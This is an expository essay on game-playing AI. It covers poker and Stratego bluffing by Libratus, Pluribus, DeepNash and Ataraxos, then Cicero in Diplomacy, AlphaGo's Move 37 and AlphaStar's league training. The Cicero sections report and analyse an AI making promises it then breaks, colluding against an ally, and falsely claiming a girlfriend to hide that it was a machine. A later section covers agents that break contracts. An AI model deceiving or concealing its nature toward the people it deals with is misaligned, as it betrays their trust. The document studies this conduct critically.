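Libratus played its match over 20 days in January 2017 against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. The four shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of which depended on how well each did relative to the others. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of so large a win by luck is 0.0002, which is very strong evidence that Libratus was better than these four players.

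According to the paper, Libratus was hard to play against because it changed its bet sizes from hand to hand, so its opponents had to keep working out new responses. The paper does not single out any individual play as surprising. The four professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus by trying unusual bet sizes of their own. Each night, Libratus computed better responses to some of the sizes they had used most, favoring those furthest from the sizes already in its blueprint.

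Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit the habits of particular players, the way a person does by bluffing more against an opponent who folds too often. Brown and Sandholm avoided such exploitation because it would have made Libratus exploitable in turn.

### Pluribus

Pluribus extended the approach to six players, where CFR no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated cost about $144. During play, Pluribus searched a limited distance ahead and assumed that each player might then follow the blueprint or one of three variants biased towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy, such as betting only on strong hands, does badly in this search because the simulated opponents can switch to the continuation that exploits it.

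Before acting, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balancing bluffs with bets on strong hands. It then plays the action it calculated for its actual hand.

In the main match, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against Pluribus each day. They used fixed aliases, so they could track one another's habits, and shared $50,000 according to their results. Facebook AI translates the program's win rate of 48 mbb/game into about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that this was lower than Libratus's rate in the two-player game, though Brown and Sandholm consider it very high for six players.

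Even with a technique that removes much of the luck from the score, the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-tailed test would double that to 0.056, just over the usual 5% threshold. The second experiment, with one professional against five copies of Pluribus, gave stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.014.

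Pluribus's strategy matched that of professionals in some ways and differed in others. Most experts avoid limping, or entering a hand by merely matching the big blind. Pluribus tried limping early in self-play and gradually stopped, except when it was in the small blind and had already paid half the big blind. But it made far more "donk bets" than professionals do. A donk bet is a bet that opens a betting round, made by a player who ended the previous round with a call. Carnegie Mellon University says people see this as a weak move that usually makes little strategic sense.

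The university also published a hand in which Pluribus "sets a trap" for the professionals. Trapping normally means playing a strong hand as if it were weak, which is Kuhn's underbidding on a larger scale.

Darren Elias, one of the two professionals who played five copies of Pluribus at once, thought its main strength was its use of mixed strategies. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that people try to do the same, but most cannot randomise perfectly and consistently. If Elias is right, Pluribus was better than people at bluffing at the right rate and without a pattern, but was not especially cunning about when to bluff.

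Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Pluribus but kept the program's code to themselves, because people play poker for money.

### Bluffing with pieces

Stratego players bluff through how they move their pieces. Each side's 40 pieces include eight Scouts, ranked 2, and a single 10, the strongest piece. The opponent can see where a piece stands but not what it is. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker one comes off the board. The exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the 10 if it attacks first. A player who sees an unknown piece advance boldly therefore has to guess whether it is strong.

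Perolat and colleagues describe three of DeepNash's bluffs from its games on the Gravon site:

- **A Scout in the role of the 10.** DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a hidden Scout. The opponent led the piece towards a Spy, evidently taking it for the 10, and lost the Spy in the attack.
- **The 10 in the role of a weak piece.** DeepNash moved its hidden 10 in a way that the opponent took for a bluff. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it.
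- **A Scout in the role of the Spy.** DeepNash brought a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. A few moves later this let DeepNash capture a 5 with a 7, before the 5 could take the Scout and expose it.

In the three chosen positions, DeepNash makes weak pieces look strong and strong pieces look weak, as Kuhn's first player does with the jack and the king. Three chosen positions cannot show how often DeepNash bluffs or how often its bluffs succeed.

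DeepNash also gave up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one game it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8, but most of the opponent's best pieces had been revealed while its own were all still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at around 70%, and won.

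The starting arrangement can mislead too. Players usually surround their flag with bombs, but DeepNash occasionally left its flag without them. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, thinks this is sound because opponents could find the flag more easily if it were always behind bombs.

### How strong the Stratego programs are

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. Its results against people are harder to judge. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, argue that DeepNash's 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon came against weak opposition. Most serious players had left the site by 2022, and only 25 appear in its final ranking for that year. The opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

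Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison, but a later result supports their claim. In demonstration games against attendees at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Ataraxos is much stronger than DeepNash. It beat Pim Niemeijer in a 20-game match and won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship. Niemeijer's match lasted three weeks, so he had time to prepare between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes Ataraxos's play as "vastly superhuman". The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

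Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches during play. A separate network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from those predictions, plays each candidate move forward up to 40 moves, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did well. This took about 1.3 seconds per move in the match. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices, hundreds of times the cost of training Ataraxos.

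People who played Ataraxos said its pieces were unusually hard to identify. It used some bluffs less often than human players do, and used others that they consider much too risky. They also said it seemed uncannily lucky, as though its opponents kept making moves that helped it. Losing players may be quick to see luck, but these impressions fit a program whose moves reveal little about its pieces.

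Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side and calls for more risk-taking and bluffing. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players, though by smaller margins than in the full game. With search, it beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws.

### What the programs represent

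A poker blueprint is a table of probabilities, plus regrets during training, and no entry records whether the opponent will be fooled. DeepNash also has no explicit model of its opponent. Perolat and colleagues say they describe its play as a human observer naturally might, using words like "deception" and "bluffing". Guinness, in *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, reports their caution that these words may refer to mental states DeepNash cannot have.

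One reply is that the numbers in the table depend on the opponent not seeing the program's card, even though the table does not describe this. In the first round of training on Kuhn poker, betting with a jack averaged −0.5 chips because opponents holding a queen or king folded half the time. If the cards were face up, the second player would soon learn to call every such bet. Betting the jack would then lose two chips instead of the one lost by passing, so the program would stop betting it.

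This reply shows only that bluffs depend on the opponent being uncertain. An opponent can be uncertain without being wrong, as in the earlier example of the player who bets one weak hand in three.

Some of the programs do come closer to representing an opponent's view. During a hand, Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current point with each set of cards it could hold. An opponent who knew its strategy would use the same probabilities to guess its cards, so Pluribus is in effect calculating what that opponent would believe. It uses the result to keep its bets balanced and does not predict that any particular player will make a mistake.

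Ataraxos receives something similar as an input. For each of its own pieces, its network receives the probability of each rank from the opponent's point of view, calculated as if the setup and all the moves had been random. This is a crude estimate of what the opponent could know, since a real opponent also infers a piece's rank from how it behaves. The network that guesses hidden pieces does not improve this estimate, because it models the opponent's pieces rather than the opponent's beliefs.

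Because DeepNash's inputs record which pieces have been revealed, Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intent is more useful on the finished Stratego program than on a poker strategy table. An experimenter could set up the position in which DeepNash chased an 8 with a hidden Scout, mark the Scout as already revealed, and see whether the chase continues. If it stopped, the finished program's behaviour, and not only its training, would depend on the opponent's ignorance. But the network might have learned only that revealed Scouts lose when they chase stronger pieces, without representing anything about what the opponent thinks.

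## Cicero's broken promises in Diplomacy

Pluribus and DeepNash mislead opponents through bets and moves. Cicero writes messages in English, so it can make a promise and break it. Its developers at Meta tried to make it honest about its plans, but Park and colleagues read the transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar". The two sides mostly agree about what Cicero did, but not about whether its promises were false when it sent them, which depends on how it plans.

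A game of Diplomacy begins in 1901 on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Players negotiate every spring and autumn, and anyone who gains 18 centres wins outright. In Cicero's league, games otherwise stopped at the end of 1908, and players shared the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. Players call a surprise attack on an ally a "stab". League players could not see usernames during a game, so it was hard to hold a stab against someone in the next game.

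### How Cicero chooses its moves

Cicero's planner starts from a model that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to imitate human players. The model uses the board and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely a person would be to give each set of orders. On its own, this kind of model is easily misled by false messages. In one position, a model playing England assigned about 94% probability to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now assigned 85% to Belgium. People rarely write such thanks without an agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

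The planner corrects for this by assuming that players also want to score well. It predicts that each player will follow the policy π that maximises

expected score of π − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is the imitation model's policy, D measures how far π strays from τ, and λ sets the cost of straying. Under this rule, a move that raises a player's expected score by λ becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as the imitation model had estimated. A high λ therefore describes someone who behaves as people usually do after such a conversation, and a low λ describes someone who would drop an agreement for a small gain. Cicero cannot tell which kind of player it faces, so the planner samples from a range of values.

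The planner makes these predictions separately for each opponent, using only Cicero's conversation with that opponent. If Cicero and Germany are plotting against England, the planner predicts England's orders without using their messages about the plot, which England can't see.

Cicero then chooses its own orders, a, by maximising

expected score of a + 0.003 × log τ(a)

The second term favours orders that fit the conversation, including Cicero's own promises, because people usually keep their promises. But its effect is small. Suppose the imitation model assigns keeping a promise 30 times the probability of breaking it. The term then adds 0.003 × log 30, or about 0.01, in favour of keeping it. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average one seventh, so Cicero will break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 0.01. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately gave Cicero this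 freedom so that it could depart from typical human play when that play was a mistake. The freedom also stops other players from talking Cicero into bad moves.

The expected scores come from a network trained through self-play without messages. Its inputs include the board and recent orders but no conversations. Attacking a neighbour may lower its estimate of Cicero's prospects, but the estimate falls no further if the attack also breaks a promise. The planner therefore doesn't account for the damage that a reputation for breaking promises could do.

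### How plans become messages

Before Cicero writes to another player, the planner gives the language model an "intent", which lists the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient to give. The planner picks the recipient's orders by choosing the best ones for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly accept. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might ask the recipient to support that move.

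To teach the language model this link between orders and words, the developers needed to label millions of human messages with intents. Players' own orders were unreliable labels because people lie and change their minds, so the developers trained a second model to work out which orders a message seemed to describe. They removed the 5% of turns in which a player was most likely to have lied from that model's training data. They estimated this by how likely the other player was to begin the next turn with something like "you lied to me last turn". In a set of 194 messages, 97% of the finished labels included the orders that the message mentioned.

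Only the labelling model was trained on the subset of the data that Park and colleagues call "truthful", although they describe this as training Cicero on it. The language model also learned from people's lies, each labelled as if the sender had meant it. This taught it to match words to orders, so during a game it would describe whatever plan it received.

The developers gave the language model Cicero's real plan to describe, though they could have given it a false one. Bakhtin and colleagues say this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and its ability to coordinate. The drawback was that Cicero might tell an opponent which territory it was about to attack.

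Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. A set of 16 classifiers screens for nonsense, and it rejected about half of the messages in league games. Another filter rejects messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. The developers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from earlier games, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It rejected 65% of the contradictory messages and 24% of the others.

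Another filter scores eight candidate messages by their predicted consequences. For each message, it predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates how well Cicero's planned orders would do against that response. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the worst three. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player would be foolish to announce truthfully that they are about to play rock.

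This filter matters for the question of intent because it selects messages by their effect on the reader. Suppose Cicero is about to attack England. If England were certain to leave its coast open whatever it read, all eight candidates would score the same and the filter would discard none. By Ward and colleagues' test, the filter's choice is therefore aimed at England's response. The filter cannot introduce a false story, since the language model wrote every candidate from the real plan. But it can favour messages that leave out the attack, and those may mislead England even if every word is true.

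### What the honesty measures covered

The measures served their purpose fairly well. Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which model had written them. Even before filtering, they judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but received no intent.

These ratings compare a message with the plan Cicero had when it wrote the message. Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. No component checks the final orders against earlier promises, and the only link between them is the weak pull towards orders that fit the conversation.

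Cicero's promises about later turns are tied even less closely to its plans. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. An intent also includes some orders for the next turn, but these come from a model that imitates what people tend to discuss. If Cicero promises to leave a border alone for the next two years, it has no plan covering that period.

### How replanning breaks a promise

A hypothetical turn shows how this can happen. Cicero is playing Austria, and Galicia, the region between Austria and Russia, is empty. At the start of the turn, the planner gives staying out of Galicia an expected score of 0.210 and entering it 0.205. Cicero plans to stay out and tells Russia so. Russia moves its armies elsewhere.

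Turkey then tells Cicero it is about to attack Russia. The planner runs again and finds that Russia will struggle to defend both borders.

| | Stay out of Galicia | Enter Galicia |
|---|---|---|
| New expected score | 0.212 | 0.230 |
| Imitation model's probability, given the promise | 60% | 2% |
| Pull towards the conversation (0.003 × log of the probability) | −0.002 | −0.012 |
| Total | 0.210 | 0.218 |

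Entering Galicia now has the higher total, so Cicero attacks. If entering had gained it less than one percentage point, Cicero would have kept its promise.

Cicero could still warn Russia, but nothing in its design prompts it to. A separate model decides when to write and to whom, based on the board and the conversations but not the plan. Two fixed rules can also trigger a message, one at the start of each turn in the first two years and the other when Cicero's initial plan for the turn involves cooperating with the recipient. A new plan to attack triggers neither rule. If Cicero does write to Russia again, the filter that weighs consequences may remove any message that reveals the attack.

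Russia ends the turn with a false belief that Cicero caused and then profited from. But the promise matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, and the component that did not send a correction had no access to the new plan.

### Four cases from the transcripts

Meta had defended Cicero before Park and colleagues published their criticism. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote in 2022 that Cicero's messages matched what it currently planned to do and that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, though it sometimes changed its mind. In their *Science* paper, the developers wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and acknowledged that some of its messages contradicted its plans.

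Park and colleagues searched the published game transcripts and found what they describe as many examples of deception that the paper had not reported. Lewis's explanation fits some of these cases much better than others.

In one case, Cicero was playing France and agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that neither would enter. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Replanning easily explains this, because a demilitarised zone is useful only if it lasts for several turns, and Cicero's plan covered only one.

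Replanning also explains why Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. This reply is not evidence of Cicero's motive, because the language model receives only lists of orders, without the planner's reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model was poor at explaining complex sets of actions, and they trained one of their filters specifically to catch bad justifications. The reply resembles what a person might write after a stab. It may still be accurate, since the planner does consider whether neighbours will attack.

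Cicero explained a ten-minute absence with a message about a girlfriend. Replanning doesn't account for this message, because no game plan was involved. The most likely cause is imitation. Players in the training data often discussed their personal lives, and the language model tended to make up similar details. The developers knew this and blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but these blocks did not stop the girlfriend message. Park and colleagues call the message a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust. It was false and helped to hide the fact that Cicero was a machine, but there is no sign that Cicero chose the excuse because it would be believed.

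The developers themselves had chosen to conceal that Cicero was a program. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and in earlier experiments without dialogue some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The developers told all the participants afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

The example that is hardest for Meta to defend comes from the same game as the demilitarised zone. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany that German forces would move into the North Sea, which is very important to England's defence. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and added that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because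 it made its offer to England only after planning the attack with Germany.

The order of events is strong evidence against Lewis's explanation, but does not quite rule it out. Cicero replans at every message, so it could have planned to help Germany, switched to helping England, and then switched back, with each message matching its plan at the time. But both reversals would have had to coincide with a change in which player Cicero was messaging. This account also weakens the defence, because an ally could hardly rely on a plan that can reverse with every message, even if Cicero reports it accurately.

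Cicero's design suggests some other explanations:

- **Out-of-date plans.** To keep up with five-minute turns, the developers ran each of Cicero's six conversations on a separate machine. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine that was writing to England, so the two could briefly work from different information.
- **Conditional promises.** An intent is a plain list of orders and cannot express "if anyone invades". An offer of conditional help may not visibly contradict any order on the list, in which case the filter would let it through.
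- **Hostile plans.** People seldom tell their victims about an attack, so the language model had few examples of how to describe a hostile plan to its target. Bakhtin and colleagues report that such plans sometimes took the model outside the range of its training data. A friendly message is what a human attacker would often write.

The transcript alone cannot show which of these happened. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers could replay the position and inspect the intent behind each message, although Cicero's outputs vary from run to run.

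Cicero's final message to Germany shows that the language model, which reads all six conversations, could describe England's mistake. The planner could use the mistake too, because it took account of what Cicero had told England when it forecast England's orders. Cicero could therefore exploit a false belief it had created, even if no part of it made the promise for that purpose. This is close to deception in the behavioural sense. Whether it meets the intentional definition depends on which explanation is right.

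Lewis's defence is incomplete even where Cicero did replan. A person who changes their mind while someone else is relying on them is normally expected to say so. Cicero's developers tried to make its promises sincere, but they gave it no way to notice when a promise had become false.

### How often Cicero breaks its word

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used 24 new games to test whether Cicero is less honest than the people it plays against, which four striking cases cannot show. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. The humans knew that some opponents were machines. They recorded their planned moves before each round of talks, marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and flagged any message they received that they thought was a lie.

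Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good.

To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to turn each message into a structured description of the moves the sender promised, then compared those moves with the sender's final orders. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real (precision 0.51), and it found about 71% of the real cases (recall 0.71).

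The program flagged 53 of Cicero's 6,960 messages to humans. About 53 × 0.51 = 27 of these should be real cases. If those 27 are 71% of all real cases, the total is about 27 / 0.71 = 38, including some that the program missed. The table applies the same correction to every group.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 38 (0.55%) |
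| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 55 (0.42%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 45 (0.88%) |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 25 (1.1%) |

The correction lowers every rate by the same proportion, so Cicero still breaks fewer commitments per message than people do. This assumes that the program is equally accurate on messages from both, which may be wrong, since Cicero and humans write differently. If the program's recall were equal for both but its precision were more than 1.6 times as high on Cicero's messages as on human ones, Cicero's rate towards humans would be higher than the human rate towards Cicero.

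A bigger problem is that Cicero sent about 205 messages per player in each game, against 107 for humans, and many of the extra messages may have contained no promises. The program flagged about as many broken commitments per player per game for Cicero (1.3) as for humans (1.4).

The program also looks only for promises about particular moves and checks no further back than the previous message, so it misses agreements to form an alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which a human playing Italy deceived Cicero with such an agreement and the program didn't detect it. The demilitarised zone and the pact with Russia were also longer-term agreements, which Cicero's design does least to protect. The study is therefore decent evidence that Cicero keeps its word about the current turn roughly as well as people do, but it provides little evidence of how reliable Cicero is as a long-term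 ally.

Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But these judgments are poor evidence of who was lying. Of the 162 messages from other humans that players marked as lies, only five (3%) were lies according to their senders. About 2% of all messages between humans were deliberate lies, so the players did little better than random guessing.

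Several things could explain the extra suspicion. Players were fairly good at working out which opponents were Cicero, and they may have distrusted a machine. Cicero also sometimes contradicts itself, which a player could easily take for lying. In a test game published by its developers, it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the move. Players may also have noticed broken alliances that the detection program could not identify.

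Deception does not seem to be the main reason Cicero wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only some could talk. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages from old games, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero was also less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a human had not already planned, the human adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other humans.

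Talking can still help against more trusting opponents. In simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero scored 32% on average against six programs that imitated human players, but only 14% if it sent no messages. The number of messages mattered more than their content, because the imitators had learned that people who send many messages tend to be friendly.

### What happens when players punish broken promises

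Humans in the 24 games reported that about 5% of their messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If so, people are honest in Diplomacy partly because they worry about the consequences of being caught lying.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from DeepMind, tested this idea with simpler programs in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. Their Diplomacy players could not write messages but could agree on contracts for the next turn. In one version, a contract was a promise of peace between two players, and in the other it specified every move both would make. Programs that could make contracts, and always kept them, won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that could not.

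The researchers then added programs that broke their contracts. The more sophisticated kind, which they call a Conditional Deviator, assumes that its partner will keep the agreement and chooses the best orders in response. It won two to three times as often as the programs that kept their word. Cicero's planner does something similar, but it allows for its partner cheating and slightly prefers to keep its own promises. Agreements that were not binding and a method for finding the best move were enough for Kramár and colleagues' programs to break promises. The programs had no language model, no human lies to imitate, and no reward for deception.

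Two kinds of response reduced the advantage. Some programs refused to make any more contracts with a player who had broken one. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, attacked the offender for the rest of the game. They chose moves to maximise

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning

with α set to 1, so that hurting the offender counted as much as helping themselves. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won less often than they did.

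Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. When contracts were promises of peace, it kept 99.8% of them and won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. In the games where it broke one, it waited until turn 82 of about 101, on average, and won just over half the time. With contracts that specified every move, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often.

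Punishment only partly solves the problem, because it also hurts the punisher. Kramár and colleagues found that Sanctioning Agents could have an incentive to stop punishing, or to start breaking contracts themselves. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents might make cooperation more stable. Cicero's league offered little of this, because players could not see who their opponents were.

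The tuned deviator kept 99.8% of its agreements, but only while breaking them gave it no advantage, so a low rate of broken commitments does not by itself show that Cicero is honest. To predict how a program with such a low rate would act against weaker or more trusting partners, one would need to know how it decides when to break a promise, as well as how often it has done so.

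## Unexpected winning moves from AlphaGo and AlphaStar

Bluffs and broken promises work because one player knows something another does not. In Go, both players see every stone, but one of AlphaGo's moves still astonished nearly everyone who watched.

An unexpected strategy is one that wins although neither the AI's designers nor expert players foresaw it. This depends on what people already know, so a strategy that is new to one opponent may be familiar to another. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz noted that some of AlphaStar's strategies were unfamiliar to the professional it beat, so it may have won partly by "out-surprising" the player instead of out-thinking them. That advantage may disappear once people have studied the strategies.

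A move can be surprising without giving anyone a false belief. Go players can set traps for each other, but AlphaGo's search mostly evaluates moves against good replies, so a trap that works only against a careless player will usually score badly.

### How AlphaGo can choose a move that people rarely play

At each step of a simulated line of play, AlphaGo follows the move a with the highest value of

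Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the move's prior probability, n(a) is how many times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c was 5 in the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

P comes from the network trained on human moves, so it reflects what people play. Q estimates which moves win, giving equal weight to quick simulated games and the value network, which learned from 30 million self-play positions. Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network supplied better priors than their stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

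Suppose a position has only two moves. The usual move has a prior of 99% and a value of 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning. The unusual move has a prior of 1% and a value of 0.30, which means a 65% chance. The search treats the unusual move's value as 0 until it has tried that move.

The first 121 simulations go to the usual move. By then its bonus has shrunk to 5 × 0.99 × 11 / 122 = 0.446, for a total of 0.546. The unusual move's bonus has grown to 5 × 0.01 × 11 / 1 = 0.55, so the search tries it, evaluates it as good and starts returning to it.

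| Simulations so far | Tries of the usual move | Tries of the unusual move |
|---|---|---|
| 121 | 121 | 0 |
| 1,000 | about 760 | about 240 |
| 2,400 | about 1,200 | about 1,200 |
| 10,000 | about 2,470 | about 7,530 |

AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, so it will choose the unusual one if it has time for more than about 2,400 simulations. A low prior delays a good move but does not rule it out. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the search in this example would not try the unusual move until after about 58,000 simulations.

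### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players had traditionally avoided such moves so early in the game because they let the opponent build solid territory along the side. A comment published by Google Arts & Culture said the move went "against all conventional teaching". Lee took 15 minutes to reply (Bailey, 2017, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*), and AlphaGo won the game.

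Google reported after the match that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This was not the chance that AlphaGo would play it, because AlphaGo uses its prior to guide the search and does not pick moves at random from it. The search is still partly random, since the quick simulated games are random and the value network evaluates the board in a randomly chosen orientation. A second search of the same position could have ended differently.

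People also play moves with such low probabilities more often than one might expect. If 100 of the 250 or so legal moves in a position each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person will play one of them about once in every 100 turns. Most of these moves will be mistakes. Move 37 stood out because a program strong enough to beat Lee had judged it the best move.

Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Calculating probabilities is still enough to explain how AlphaGo could find the move. Its value estimates came from its own games, so they could favour a move to which its model of human play gave a very low probability.

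### Move 78

In the fourth game, Lee was losing until he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board at move 78. Google also put the chance of Lee playing this move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said during the game that the program had made its mistake at move 79 but did not detect the problem until about move 87.

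The formula may explain how AlphaGo missed Lee's move. AlphaGo uses priors based on human play for both its own moves and its opponent's replies. All of its simulations start from the current position, but only a fraction reach any particular position several moves later. A strong reply with a tiny prior may therefore get no simulations, and AlphaGo will then overrate the moves that allow it. Researchers have since trained programs to find weaknesses in Go systems.

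### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, began with random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that provides both the prior and the value. The program runs 1,600 simulations for each move in self-play. Training then adjusts the network so that its value predicts the winner and its prior matches how often the search tried each move.

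Training can therefore improve the prior using the search results. In the two-move example, the unusual move started with a prior of 1% but received 75% of the first 10,000 simulations. Training like AlphaGo Zero's would push the move's prior towards 75%, so later searches would explore it immediately. A prior trained only on human games would stay at 1%.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. Both training without human data and using a better network contributed to this result. Two changes to the network's design each raised the program's rating by about 600 Elo points; a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

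For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, which suggests that past a certain point, playing more like a human expert did not mean playing better.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people already knew. It found several standard corner sequences. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was common among professionals, but it later played a new variation more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing chases that human beginners learn early.

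### AlphaStar's league

Human data mattered much more in StarCraft II than in Go. In a simplified test by Vinyals and colleagues, a version of AlphaStar trained without human data had a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. A version trained with all their methods of using human data was rated 1,540. Recordings of human games gave AlphaStar a starting policy and a range of opening strategies to practise. A penalty for departing from human play kept it from abandoning those strategies too soon.

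The league then tested those strategies against one another. It trained 12 agents at a time, divided equally among the game's three factions, or "races":

- **Three main agents**, which trained to beat everyone. About half of their games were against saved players, chosen mostly from those they found hardest to beat.
- **Three main exploiters**, which trained only against the main agents and their earlier versions. Once an exploiter could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the league saved a copy of it, then reset the exploiter to its human-trained starting point to look for another weakness.
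- **Six league exploiters**, which looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

The main agents played each saved opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)^k, where w is the main agent's win rate against that opponent and k sets how strongly the selection favours difficult opponents. If k is 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

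An exploiter's strategy can be useful in training even if it loses to most other players. In the simplified test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The exploiters were specialists that other players could beat, while the main agents had few consistent weaknesses against one another.

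In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues later improved on AlphaStar's league training by giving exploiter agents specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

### What professionals found unusual

In its first matches against professionals, in December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both 5–0. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), describes how strategies changed as the league of agents trained. Early agents favoured risky rushes. Later ones trained more workers than usual at a base, or sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's economy.

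TLO said that AlphaStar turned well-known strategies "on their head", and that some of its strategies were new to him. MaNa was surprised by how human its style looked. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised the project, called the later version's play "unimaginably unusual" in DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019).

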